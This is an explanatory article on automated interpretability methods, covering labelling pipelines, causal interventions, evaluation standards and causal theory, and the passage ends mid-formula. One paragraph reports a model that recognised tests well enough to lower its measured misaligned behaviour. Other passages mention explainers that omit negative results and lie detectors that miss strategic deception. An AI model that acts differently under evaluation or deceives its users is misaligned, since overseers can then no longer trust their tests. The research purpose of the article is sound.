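# Automated interpretability: the requirements of reliability, scale and causal grounding

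## What automated interpretability is

Automated interpretability is the use of algorithms and AI models to find, describe or check the internal workings of a neural network, tasks that people once did by hand. Developers choose how a network learns, and training then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the network performs well. Anyone with access can read those numbers, but reading them does not explain how the network reaches an answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by picking out parts of the network, guessing what each part does and testing those guesses with experiments.

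Explaining the parts of a model behind a single behaviour has typically taken several researchers a lot of time (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*). OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons in one version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and current models are far larger. In automated interpretability, the network under study is called the target model, and the AI model that writes the explanation is called the explainer.

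### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year. If Y is 2000, a competent model continues with "2001". To produce this answer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer.

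A neuron is a unit that produces one number per token. If a neuron takes a high value on "2000" and other years and stays near zero elsewhere, researchers say that it fires on years. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another. In the example, a head might carry "2000" from the middle of the prompt to the last word, "is", where the model predicts what comes next.

Single neurons often make poor units of study. Many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property that researchers call polysemanticity, so the year neuron might turn out to fire on prices and on football scores too. Much recent work therefore looks at features. A feature is a direction in the activations, in effect a fixed pattern across many neurons at once, that researchers take to stand for one concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a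 survey of the field, write the idea as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activation on input $x$, $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. They treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the original activation. One SAE typically yields tens of thousands of features, which might include "years in the early 2000s".

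A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. For the year prompt, it might consist of the head that moves "2000" to the end of the sentence and some later neurons that turn it into "2001". "Component" here means a neuron, head, feature or whole circuit.

### The labelling pipeline

The best-known automated method gives each component a short written description and then grades that description. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for neurons, and others soon applied it to SAE features. The protocol in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) illustrates each step.

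1. Train an SAE on the target model's activations to extract features. (Bills and colleagues had no such step, since they worked on neurons directly.)
2. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Record how active the feature is on every token and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activation and show five of them to the explainer, GPT-4 in this case, with the number beside each token. Ask it when the feature fires. Its answer is the label.
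4. Give the label to a second model, the simulator, together with five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The simulator does not see the real activations and has to predict a value for each token from the label alone.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real values.

The result of the last step is the simulation score. With $p_t$ for the predicted and $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, and bars for averages, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

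$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2 \sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

An invented example with eight tokens shows how it behaves. The first label is "the years 2000 and 2001", the second "words about business".

| Token | The | firm | opened | in | 2000 | and | lost | money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the years 2000 and 2001" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
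| Predicted from "words about business" | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The first label scores 0.97 and the second −0.47. A perfect match in shape would score 1, and chance would give 0. The measure is a correlation, so it ignores overall level. A simulator whose predictions were all half the real values would still score 1.

Researchers have since added scores that take less compute or measure different things. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) compares simulation with three of them. In detection, a model reads whole passages and judges from the label which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model makes the same judgment about marked tokens within a passage. Purity measures whether high activations occur only where the concept is present. All four scores compare a label with activity that the experimenter has recorded but not manipulated.

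### Correlation and intervention

If the year neuron has the label "years" and a high simulation score, its activity correlates with years in the text, but the target model may not use that activity. Huang and colleagues distinguish between information that a model encodes and information that it uses. The neuron may fire on every year in the corpus while the model computes "2001" by some other route, in which case removing the neuron would not change the answer.

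A label that covers only a neuron's input cannot distinguish between functions that respond to the same input. The web page that accompanied OpenAI's 2023 work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, acknowledges this limitation with the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences.

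To separate them, an experimenter has to change the component's activity and watch the output. This is a causal intervention, and it has two main forms.

Ablation replaces a neuron's activity with a reference value. Zero is the easiest choice, but it is not necessarily neutral for a neuron. Setting the activity to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training and break the output for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. Many researchers prefer the neuron's average over some set of texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that using the average deletes only the information that varies within that set. If every text has the form "The year after Y is", mean ablation removes the information about which year it is but keeps the fact that there is a year. Averaging over general web text would remove much of both. Careful researchers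 who choose different reference values can therefore see different effects from ablating the same neuron.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity with the value that component had on a different input. (Some versions are also known as resample ablation.) Huang and colleagues describe the test for the year neuron. The model first runs on "The year after 2000 is", and the neuron's value is stored. The model then runs on "The year after 2023 is" with the stored value in place of the neuron's own, while everything else proceeds normally. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should switch to "2001". If the model still answers "2024", the neuron did not carry the year in a way that mattered for this task.

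Barez and colleagues give the general measure of the effect:

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

Here $f$ is the target model, $S$ is the component, $\tilde h$ is the replacement value, and $M$ is a number computed from the output. For the year task, $M$ could be the model's raw score for "2024" minus its raw score for "2001". If $M$ is 6 in the normal run and patching changes it to −4, the effect is 10 and the neuron matters a great deal. If $M$ stays at 6, the effect is zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) generally recommends two-prompt techniques over ablation, partly because they tend to keep the model closer to its normal range.

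An effect of zero may mean that the model doesn't use the neuron, or that other components make up for it when an experimenter disables it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of self-repair in language models. The result also depends on the task, since a neuron that plays no part in adding one to a year might still help to compare two years. Huang and colleagues accept this limit and argue that each further task without an effect should lower confidence in the label.

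Interventions can also reveal an effect that the label does not mention. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an SAE feature that activates on "cat" and "kitten", but amplifying it makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The label "cats" fits the inputs that activate the feature but poorly describes its effect on the output.

Bills and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing the simulation score with ablation scoring, which takes more compute. Ablation scoring sets the neuron to chosen values and compares the resulting output distributions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) takes Bills and colleagues' comparison as evidence that correlation is a reasonable stand-in for causal importance. Huang and colleagues audited the same set of labels by patching and reached a much less favourable conclusion.

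### Three degrees of automation

Automated methods differ in how much of the research they automate. The least autonomous are fixed search algorithms. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced the standard one, ACDC, which runs all the patching experiments needed to find a circuit. ACDC treats the target model as a graph of components and connections, starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection, it patches in the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. Otherwise, it keeps the connection and moves on to those that feed into it. A person still chooses the task, the prompts, the corrupted prompts and the threshold, and the resulting circuit diagram doesn't describe what its components do.

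When an explainer works in one pass, people decide in advance what evidence to collect, and the explainer reads it once and writes a description. The labelling pipeline is the usual example. The evidence can include results from interventions. Haklay and colleagues built a one-pass system for circuits in which the explainer, Claude Opus 4.1, received attention patterns, patching results and other measurements for ten prompts and had to state each component's role without requesting more evidence.

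In the version of the same system that works as an interpretability agent, the model reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that would explain them, and chooses the next experiments, including the prompts to run them on. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. To test whether one attention head responded only to acts of giving, the agent wrote a new prompt in which one person talks to the other. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component.

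Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built HyVE, an agent that follows a stricter loop. HyVE observes a component and proposes a role for it. It then plans an ablation or patching experiment, specifying which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it, before coding and running the experiment. If the hypothesis is refuted, HyVE treats it as ruled out in the next round. Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, works on SAE features. It takes up to ten rounds to revise separate hypotheses about what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two connect.

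A single project can use different degrees of automation at successive stages. Khan and colleagues observe that algorithms such as ACDC have largely automated locating a circuit, while people still explain the circuit's parts. Both their agent and the one from Haklay and colleagues start from a circuit that has already been found.

### What researchers ask of these methods

Whatever its degree of automation, a method must meet three requirements before people can trust its output. Reliability means that a second run with a different random seed, sample of texts or prompt wording should give the same explanation, and that users should know how often the explanations are wrong and find that rate acceptable. Scale means that the method works on very large models at an affordable cost. Causal grounding means that someone has tested the explanation by changing the component, and the output changed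 as the explanation predicted.

Agreement between runs, properly called stability, is only half of reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues use "reliability" to mean agreement alone, though they make clear that agreement is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

A label can be stable without being accurate, as an argument from Huang and colleagues shows. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but never on "2001", and an explainer that tends to generalise slightly too far labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The explainer may well produce the same label in each of a hundred runs, making it perfectly stable even though half of what it covers is wrong.

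The simulation score will rarely reveal the mistake. The five strongly activating fragments all contain "2000", for which the label is correct, so only a random fragment containing "2001" could expose the error. If one fragment in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random fragments does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of scoring runs, the label scores very well. If the sample did include a fragment such as "Sales fell in 2001, not in 2000", the simulator would predict 10 on both years, the neuron would fire only on "2000", and the correlation would drop to about 0.65.

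Human analysts make mistakes of this kind too, but Barez and colleagues note that their mistakes are at least somewhat independent, whereas a single explainer can repeat its systematic errors across every feature it labels. Comparing its labels with a second batch from the same explainer will not reveal an error that both batches share. Huang and colleagues detect the error by building test sentences from the label itself. Half of these sentences contain "2001", and the neuron does not activate on any of them.

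## The standards that researchers have proposed

Most researchers want reliability, scale and causal grounding in some form but disagree about how to measure them. The most detailed proposal comes from Barez and colleagues, whose survey contains a framework for scoring any interpretability method and a separate set of safeguards for automated ones.

### Five dimensions

The framework is meant to make methods easier to compare. Researchers usually score SAEs on how well they rebuild activations and circuits on how much of a behaviour they recover. They score steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, on how far the behaviour shifts. People use all three to steer models, but the scores have no common scale. Barez and colleagues also complain that researchers often report hand-picked examples, leave out simple baselines and say little about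 whether a second run would give the same result. They propose scoring every method on five dimensions. The right-hand column below applies each one to a neuron labelled "years".

| Dimension | Question | Test for the year neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the measured effects of intervening? | Compare the neuron's score with the change in the answer after patching |
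| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Count the year prompts on which the neuron has an effect |
| Stability | Do the findings hold across seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Rerun the explainer and reword the prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Ablate the neuron, then everything else, and check unrelated tasks |
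| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Ask people to predict the model's answers with and without the label |

Attribution faithfulness matters because some methods estimate a component's importance without intervening on it. Write $a(S,x)$ for the importance that a method assigns to component $S$ on prompt $x$, and $s(S,x)$ for the intervention effect defined earlier. The survey offers two ways to compare them:

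$$\text{EffectAgreement} = \rho\big(a(S,x),\,s(S,x)\big) \qquad \text{EffectError} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|a(S,x)-s(S,x)|\,\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is a correlation across prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them. Suppose a method gives the year neuron scores of 2, 4 and 6 on three prompts, and patching shows effects of 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is 1, but the average error is 4 because the method underestimates every effect by half, so both are worth reporting.

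A third measure, counterfactual effect recovery, is the share of the difference between two prompts that a single patched component carries across:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{M(x_1 \text{ after patching}) - M(x_1)}{M(x_2) - M(x_1)}$$

Let $M$ again be the model's score for "2024" minus its score for "2001". Suppose $M$ is 6 on "The year after 2023 is" and −6 on "The year after 2000 is", a difference of −12. If patching the neuron from the second prompt into the first lowers $M$ to −4, a change of −10, recovery is −10 divided by −12, or 0.83. The ratio becomes unreliable when $M$ is nearly the same on both prompts. With values of 6 and 5.9, a patch that lowered $M$ by 1 would give a recovery of 10. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this fault and point to a bounded alternative that Wu and Barez published in 2026.

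Completeness has a similar weakness. For an SAE, one measure is loss recovery, which compares the target model's prediction error $L$ under three conditions:

$$\text{LossRecovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

If the intact model has a loss of 3.0, ablating the layer raises it to 7.0, and substituting the SAE's reconstruction gives 3.4, then recovery is 0.90. But the survey allows ablation with zeros, averages or random noise. If a different choice raised the ablated loss to 12, the same SAE's recovery would be about 0.96.

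Behavioural coverage, another measure of completeness, is the fraction of prompts on which intervening has an effect of at least a threshold $\tau$. Suppose patching the year neuron has an effect of 8 on six prompts out of ten, 2 on three and 0 on the last. Coverage is 90% if $\tau$ is 1 and 60% if $\tau$ is 5.

The main test of human interpretability is whether an explanation helps people predict a model's answers. If people correctly predict 55% of the answers on new inputs without the explanation and 70% with it, its utility is 0.15. The survey has a similar measure for repairing errors and a third for whether different readers interpret an explanation the same way. The readers' backgrounds matter, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor, and vice versa.

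To apply the framework, researchers first specify the model, layers and behaviour they will study and set criteria for success. They then choose baselines, such as random directions or individual neurons, and run the method with different seeds and settings. Finally, they score it on all five dimensions and publish every score and the failures. The baselines matter because ablating almost any large set of components will damage a model. A causal test therefore means little unless the experimenter also ablates a random set of the same size.

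Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point and list its limits. Other formulas could be equally good, results may depend on the task, and human studies are slow and subjective. Scoring a method on everything may also take too many resources for large studies. This last limit is a particular problem for automated interpretability, because someone who has labelled ten million features could apply the framework only to a sample of them. The five dimensions also don't include scale or the overall error rate of a batch of explanations.

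### Guardrails for automated methods

The same survey discusses large batches separately and begins with the risks. Besides the repeated systematic errors described earlier, Barez and colleagues worry about automation bias, in which readers trust automated explanations too much. A language model can produce a report that looks rigorous but leaves out negative results, or adjust its explanation to what the user seems to want to hear. The survey also describes a feedback loop. If developers use automated explanations to improve a model and later use that model as an explainer, its errors can reinforce themselves, and scores may rise with no gain in understanding.

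Their answer has five layers:

1. Human experts review a random sample of explanations, for example 5%, spread over different kinds of feature and levels of difficulty. The reviewers do not know which ones automated checks have already flagged or verified.
2. The pipeline explains the same component several times, with different settings or different explainers, and sends inconsistent results to review. It also tests a fraction of explanations by methods such as activation patching and tracks how many fail.
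3. Auditors build features with activation patterns designed to fool the explainer and find out whether they do.
4. Auditors test the pipeline on components whose function they already know. The pipeline attaches a calibrated confidence to its explanations and an estimated error rate to its findings.
5. Regulators treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it passes a human or causal check. They require reproducible versions for safety-relevant uses and reassess old analyses when the pipeline or the target model changes.

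These layers cover much of what the five dimensions leave out, especially the error rate. They would also help with an explainer that over-generalises, as in the label "the years 2000 and 2001". A second explainer would reveal the mistake only if it did not over-generalise in the same way, but testing the first explainer on a neuron known to fire only on 2000 would reveal it directly.

### How many explanations people need to check

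The 5% in the first layer is only an example, but it shows why reviewing a fixed fraction is a poor rule. With ten million explanations, people would have to review 500,000. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than 41,000 hours, or about 23 years of full-time work.

Fortunately, the precision of an error estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the fraction it represents, provided the whole collection is much larger. If a share $p$ of the explanations is wrong, the chance of drawing $n$ at random and finding no error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

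$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 checks, the result is 0.99% whether the collection holds a hundred thousand explanations or ten million. The table also gives results for the more likely case, in which reviewers find some errors.

| Explanations checked | Highest plausible error rate if none is wrong | Plausible range if 10% of the sample is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
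| 300 | 1.0% | 7.1% to 13.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.0% to 11.1% |
| 500,000 | 0.0006% | 9.9% to 10.1% |

A 5% rule therefore requires far more checks than are needed to estimate the overall error rate of a huge collection, but too few for a small one. For a thousand explanations it requires only 50 checks, and even if those found no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%.

A low average error rate can hide the failures that matter most. An error rate of 1% across ten million features means 100,000 wrong explanations, which may not be spread evenly. Suppose that 100 features track whether the model is deceiving its user, and the explainer has mislabelled every one. A random sample of 300 features has a 0.3% chance of including any of them. The sample of 500,000 would include about five, so the extra reviews do help. But five errors would barely change the average, and a reviewer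 would still have to recognise what they had in common.

A less laborious remedy is to divide the features into groups and sample each group. Sampling 300 features from each of twenty groups would take 6,000 reviews and give a separate bound for each group. This fits the survey's advice to cover different kinds of feature. Barez and colleagues suggest elsewhere that human investigators concentrate on features with safety-relevant descriptions. But if the explainer has labelled a deception feature "polite phrases", those investigators will not select it for closer study. Researchers would therefore have to form the groups using something other than the labels, such as each feature's measured effect on the output.

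The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every wrong explanation. If they notice only 70%, a clean sample of 300 bounds the true error rate at 1.4% instead of 1%. If they notice 20%, the bound is 5%. They could miss nearly all mistakes of some kinds. A reviewer who sees only the text fragments on which the neuron fires most strongly has no more evidence than the explainer had, and will usually approve a wrong explanation such as "the years 2000 and 2001".

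False alarms by reviewers inflate the estimated error rate. Suppose 1% of explanations are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of those but also reject 5% of the correct ones. In a sample of 300, they would reject about 17, of which only about two would be wrong. A review programme therefore needs to include some explanations of known quality, to measure how often reviewers make mistakes.

### Ambitious interpretability

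The survey's dimensions don't specify how much of a model must be explained. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) sets the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote the post as a personal view. He compares understanding a mechanism to using a proper debugger. A programmer without one prints out a few values at a time and builds up a misleading picture. He also argues that future models will differ from present ones, and that someone who knows why a safety technique works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

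Gao admits that nobody has a fully rigorous definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it with two kinds of test. The first, for features, replaces the real activations in the target model with the predicted values and checks whether the model's performance drops. This is much harder to pass than the simulation score, which only measures how well the predicted values correlate with the real ones. In the earlier example, the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" scored 0.97 despite missing small activations on "in" and "and". If later layers use those activations, the substitution will lower the model's performance, even though missing them barely affects the correlation.

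The second kind of test applies causal scrubbing to circuits. A researcher states which inputs a component should treat as equivalent, swaps the component's activations between them, and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. If the year neuron carries only the year, replacing its activation in "The year after 2000 is" with its activation from "Sales fell in 2000" should not change the model's behaviour.

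According to Gao, every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve. As an example of progress, he compares his team's work with a circuit that researchers published in 2022 for a simple behaviour. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not cover the model's other main type of layer. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also used a stricter ablation, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text instead of over the task's own prompts.

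Gao concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the older work studied an existing model. He also says that the approach cannot scale to the largest models, although it may teach researchers things that help with those models. Researchers also have little incentive to meet a stricter test, because the resulting paper may report a circuit no more striking than earlier ones. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

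One reply under the post questions whether the goal makes sense, because a large model has absorbed more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. The commenter argues that unlimited time for each question would not help much, since answering with certainty means ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network. Settling for a well-supported answer is more realistic, but self-repair makes even that hard, and the result begins to look like the pragmatic approach.

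### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up its earlier goal of complete reverse-engineering. In late 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended judging research by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a problem researchers expect to face with future ones. To decide whether a task is suitable, researchers should ask whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to solving the larger problem.

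The team's main evidence is its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations for a given number of active features, and says that it learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful. An error of zero would be excellent but looks unattainable, and the team could not say how useful it was to reduce the error without eliminating it. Loss recovery, the completeness measure from the survey, has the same problem. The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. SAEs were useful, however, for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

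In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), the head of the team, draws on a case from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Google DeepMind counts this as a success for partial understanding. The post also acknowledges that the main difficulty with such experiments is showing that the new behaviour comes from suppressing test awareness and not from a side effect of the steering.

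A proxy task can test understanding as well as control. In one study that the team cites, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked others who did not know the goal to find it. A proxy task can also test a single falsifiable prediction. For example, if one direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, ablating that direction should make the model comply.

The team's most contentious claim is that ambitious work should also be judged by practical results on tasks, not by approximation error. This would change what counts as progress for Gao, whose small circuits meet stricter causal tests but have yet to be used to solve a practical problem with a deployed model. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that major discoveries rarely come with a predictable use, and that Newton and Darwin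 could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone promised a result within ten years. Another participant answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which success at the task could fail to reflect progress toward the real goal, and to change the task when they find one. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong that broadly supports the approach, objects that this advice does not tell researchers how to notice that a task has stopped tracking its goal. The objection is strong when the goal concerns future models, because the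 evidence needed to check the task against the goal does not exist yet.

### Whether experts catch errors

A third standard judges an explanation by how well it serves the user. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026, Barez imagines a family doctor who doubts a diagnosis that an AI system has suggested and asks for the reason. A good explanation lets the doctor see where the system went wrong. If it persuades the doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, it has failed, however clear it seemed.

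The proposed experiment gives experts a set of predictions, some with known errors, and counts how many errors they catch with the explanation. Comparison groups receive no explanation, the model's own account of its reasoning, or a generic map of which inputs mattered. The experiment also records speed and false positives, which are correct predictions that the experts reject. If false positives weren't counted, experts could score higher just by rejecting more predictions. Suppose that 20 of 100 diagnoses are wrong, and that unaided doctors catch 8 of them while rejecting 4 correct ones. If doctors with an explanation catch 14 errors but reject 20 correct diagnoses, the explanation may simply have made them more suspicious.

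Barez contrasts this standard with systems that researchers train to answer questions about a model's activations and grade on accuracy. He argues that such a system could give answers that sound right without helping anyone find a mistake. He proposes treating the outcome of intervention as the ground truth instead. If an expert asks for a correction, and changing the component that the system identified fixes the problem, the system identified the right component.

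A successful correction does not prove that the explanation behind it was right, as an example in Barez's agenda shows. A component seems to represent a patient's age but in fact represents risk factors in general. Removing it may well stop the model from giving too much weight to age, but it will also damage legitimate assessments of risk. Only tests on other patients would show that the explanation was wrong. Barez plans to test for side effects, and to check faithfulness separately by changing whatever is important according to the explanation. The agenda is a proposal, with no results so far on whether experts catch more errors.

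### Agreement, dispute and the missing pass mark

Despite these differences, these researchers all accept that an explanation should hold up when someone intervenes on the model. Gao wants to replace whole sets of activations, Google DeepMind accepts predicting the effects of ablation as a proxy task, and Barez treats intervention as the final test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, also distinguishes correlational from causal descriptions. It argues that fully automating the current pipelines would not be enough, because methods for finding circuits have faults that automation would carry over.

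Barez and colleagues and Google DeepMind also both insist on comparing a new method with simple alternatives. For the field as a whole, Lan and colleagues (2026) called for a common platform where researchers could track and audit claims across papers, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) proposed judging explanations by criteria from several schools in the philosophy of science. Barez and colleagues consider both proposals largely conceptual and want concrete protocols and benchmarks alongside them.

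Researchers disagree about what an explanation is for. Anthropic's steering vector is a clear success by Google DeepMind's standard, because it repaired a safety test that had stopped working. By Gao's standard it explains very little, since nobody learned how the model recognises a test. A fully verified circuit in a tiny model would succeed by Gao's standard and fail by Google DeepMind's, and it would mean nothing to Barez's doctor. More data will not settle this on its own, because the three standards serve different decisions. A partial explanation can be enough to fix a known fault, but ruling out hidden deception requires a nearly complete one.

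None of these proposals justifies a pass mark. Barez and colleagues say that thresholds in their framework may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against experience. The year neuron's coverage was 90% or 60% depending on a cut-off that has no theoretical basis, and researchers would still have to justify either figure as good enough. The tolerable error rate also depends on the use. A researcher who searches ten million labels for features related to medicine can tolerate one wrong label in ten, because she will test the promising ones anyway. But a single wrong label could mislead an auditor who concludes from the same labels that the model has no feature for deception. To justify a threshold for either use, researchers would have to measure how often wrong explanations lead to wrong decisions.

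## What theory says about causal and unique explanations

The main proposed standards all rely on intervention, but an intervention proves less than it may seem to. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation helps specify what it does prove. Formal work on neural networks also shows that rival explanations can pass the same causal test, and that finding the best explanation can take more computation than is feasible.

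### Three levels of causal claim

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, is about which things occur together in observed data. The second, intervention, is about what happens on average when someone changes one thing. The third, counterfactuals, is about how a single past case would have turned out if one thing had been different. Evidence at one level cannot by itself establish a claim at a higher one.

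*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to a model that refuses some requests and complies with others.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Refusal is predictable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
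| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? | The model would have refused on that occasion | The same change would work on other prompts |

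A high simulation score for a label supports only a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues add that these scores can be high even for random structure, which has no learned concepts to label.

Patching can show that changing one attention head is enough to change whether a model refuses certain prompts. But other heads might have the same effect, and the model might refuse as usual without this one. A researcher can therefore call the head a mechanism for refusal, but needs more evidence to call it the only one.

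Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could take about half the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because a paper described a patching result with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". This was a pilot study in which language models did most of the classifying, and the figure depends on how literally readers take verbs that many researchers use loosely.

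The counterfactual level is the hardest to reach. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a counterfactual question is whether it would have answered "Rome" had layer 5 held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the unobserved conditions behind the actual run, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step.

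That seems too strict for questions about raw activations. A researcher can fix the prompt, the weights and the random seed, then repeat the same run with one activation changed, which no doctor can do with a patient. Joshi and colleagues themselves leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. The difficulty remains for questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had not taken the request for a joke. Answering that requires knowing which change in the activations amounts to "not taking it for a joke".

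### When a finding carries over

Even a sound causal result may not hold on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rewords the question, and classifiers that fail on unfamiliar data. They recommend the theory of transportability, which sets out when an effect measured in one population also holds in another.

The basic method is to identify what differs between two settings and measure how the effect depends on it. Suppose that ablating a component stops refusals on 90% of short prompts but only 40% of long ones. If 80% of the test prompts are short, the overall effect is 80%. If only 20% of the prompts in real use are short, it falls to 50%. In general,

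$$E_{\text{new}} = \sum_z E(z)\,P_{\text{new}}(z)$$

where $z$ is the property that differs (here, length), $E(z)$ is the effect measured at each value of $z$, and $P_{\text{new}}(z)$ is how common that value is in the new setting.

The formula assumes that the effect at each length stays the same. A new jailbreak might bypass the component entirely, and reweighting the old measurements would not predict that. Applying a finding to another model is harder still, because the second model has its own neurons and directions, so the researcher must first find a counterpart to the original component. According to Joshi and colleagues, interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools. It is still an open question whether researchers can use them to predict which prompts an edit will work on before anyone edits the model.

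### Causal abstraction

Researchers can test a claim about how a network computes its answer by writing the claim as an algorithm and comparing how the algorithm and the network respond to interventions. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They treat the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that compute some variables from others. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value and leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged. Roughly, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching results.

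The standard test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the new output. Take a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis that one internal site holds the sum of the first two. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 8, 5), and record the activation at the site. If the hypothesis is right, this activation stands for 12.
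3. Run the base input again with the source activation at the site.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 12 + 3 = 15.

Other hypotheses about the site predict different outputs:

| What the site holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| The first number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The second number only | 1 + 8 + 3 = 12 |
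| The total of all three | 17 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

One correct prediction could be luck, so the full definition covers every pair of inputs. For every base $b$ and source $s$, it requires

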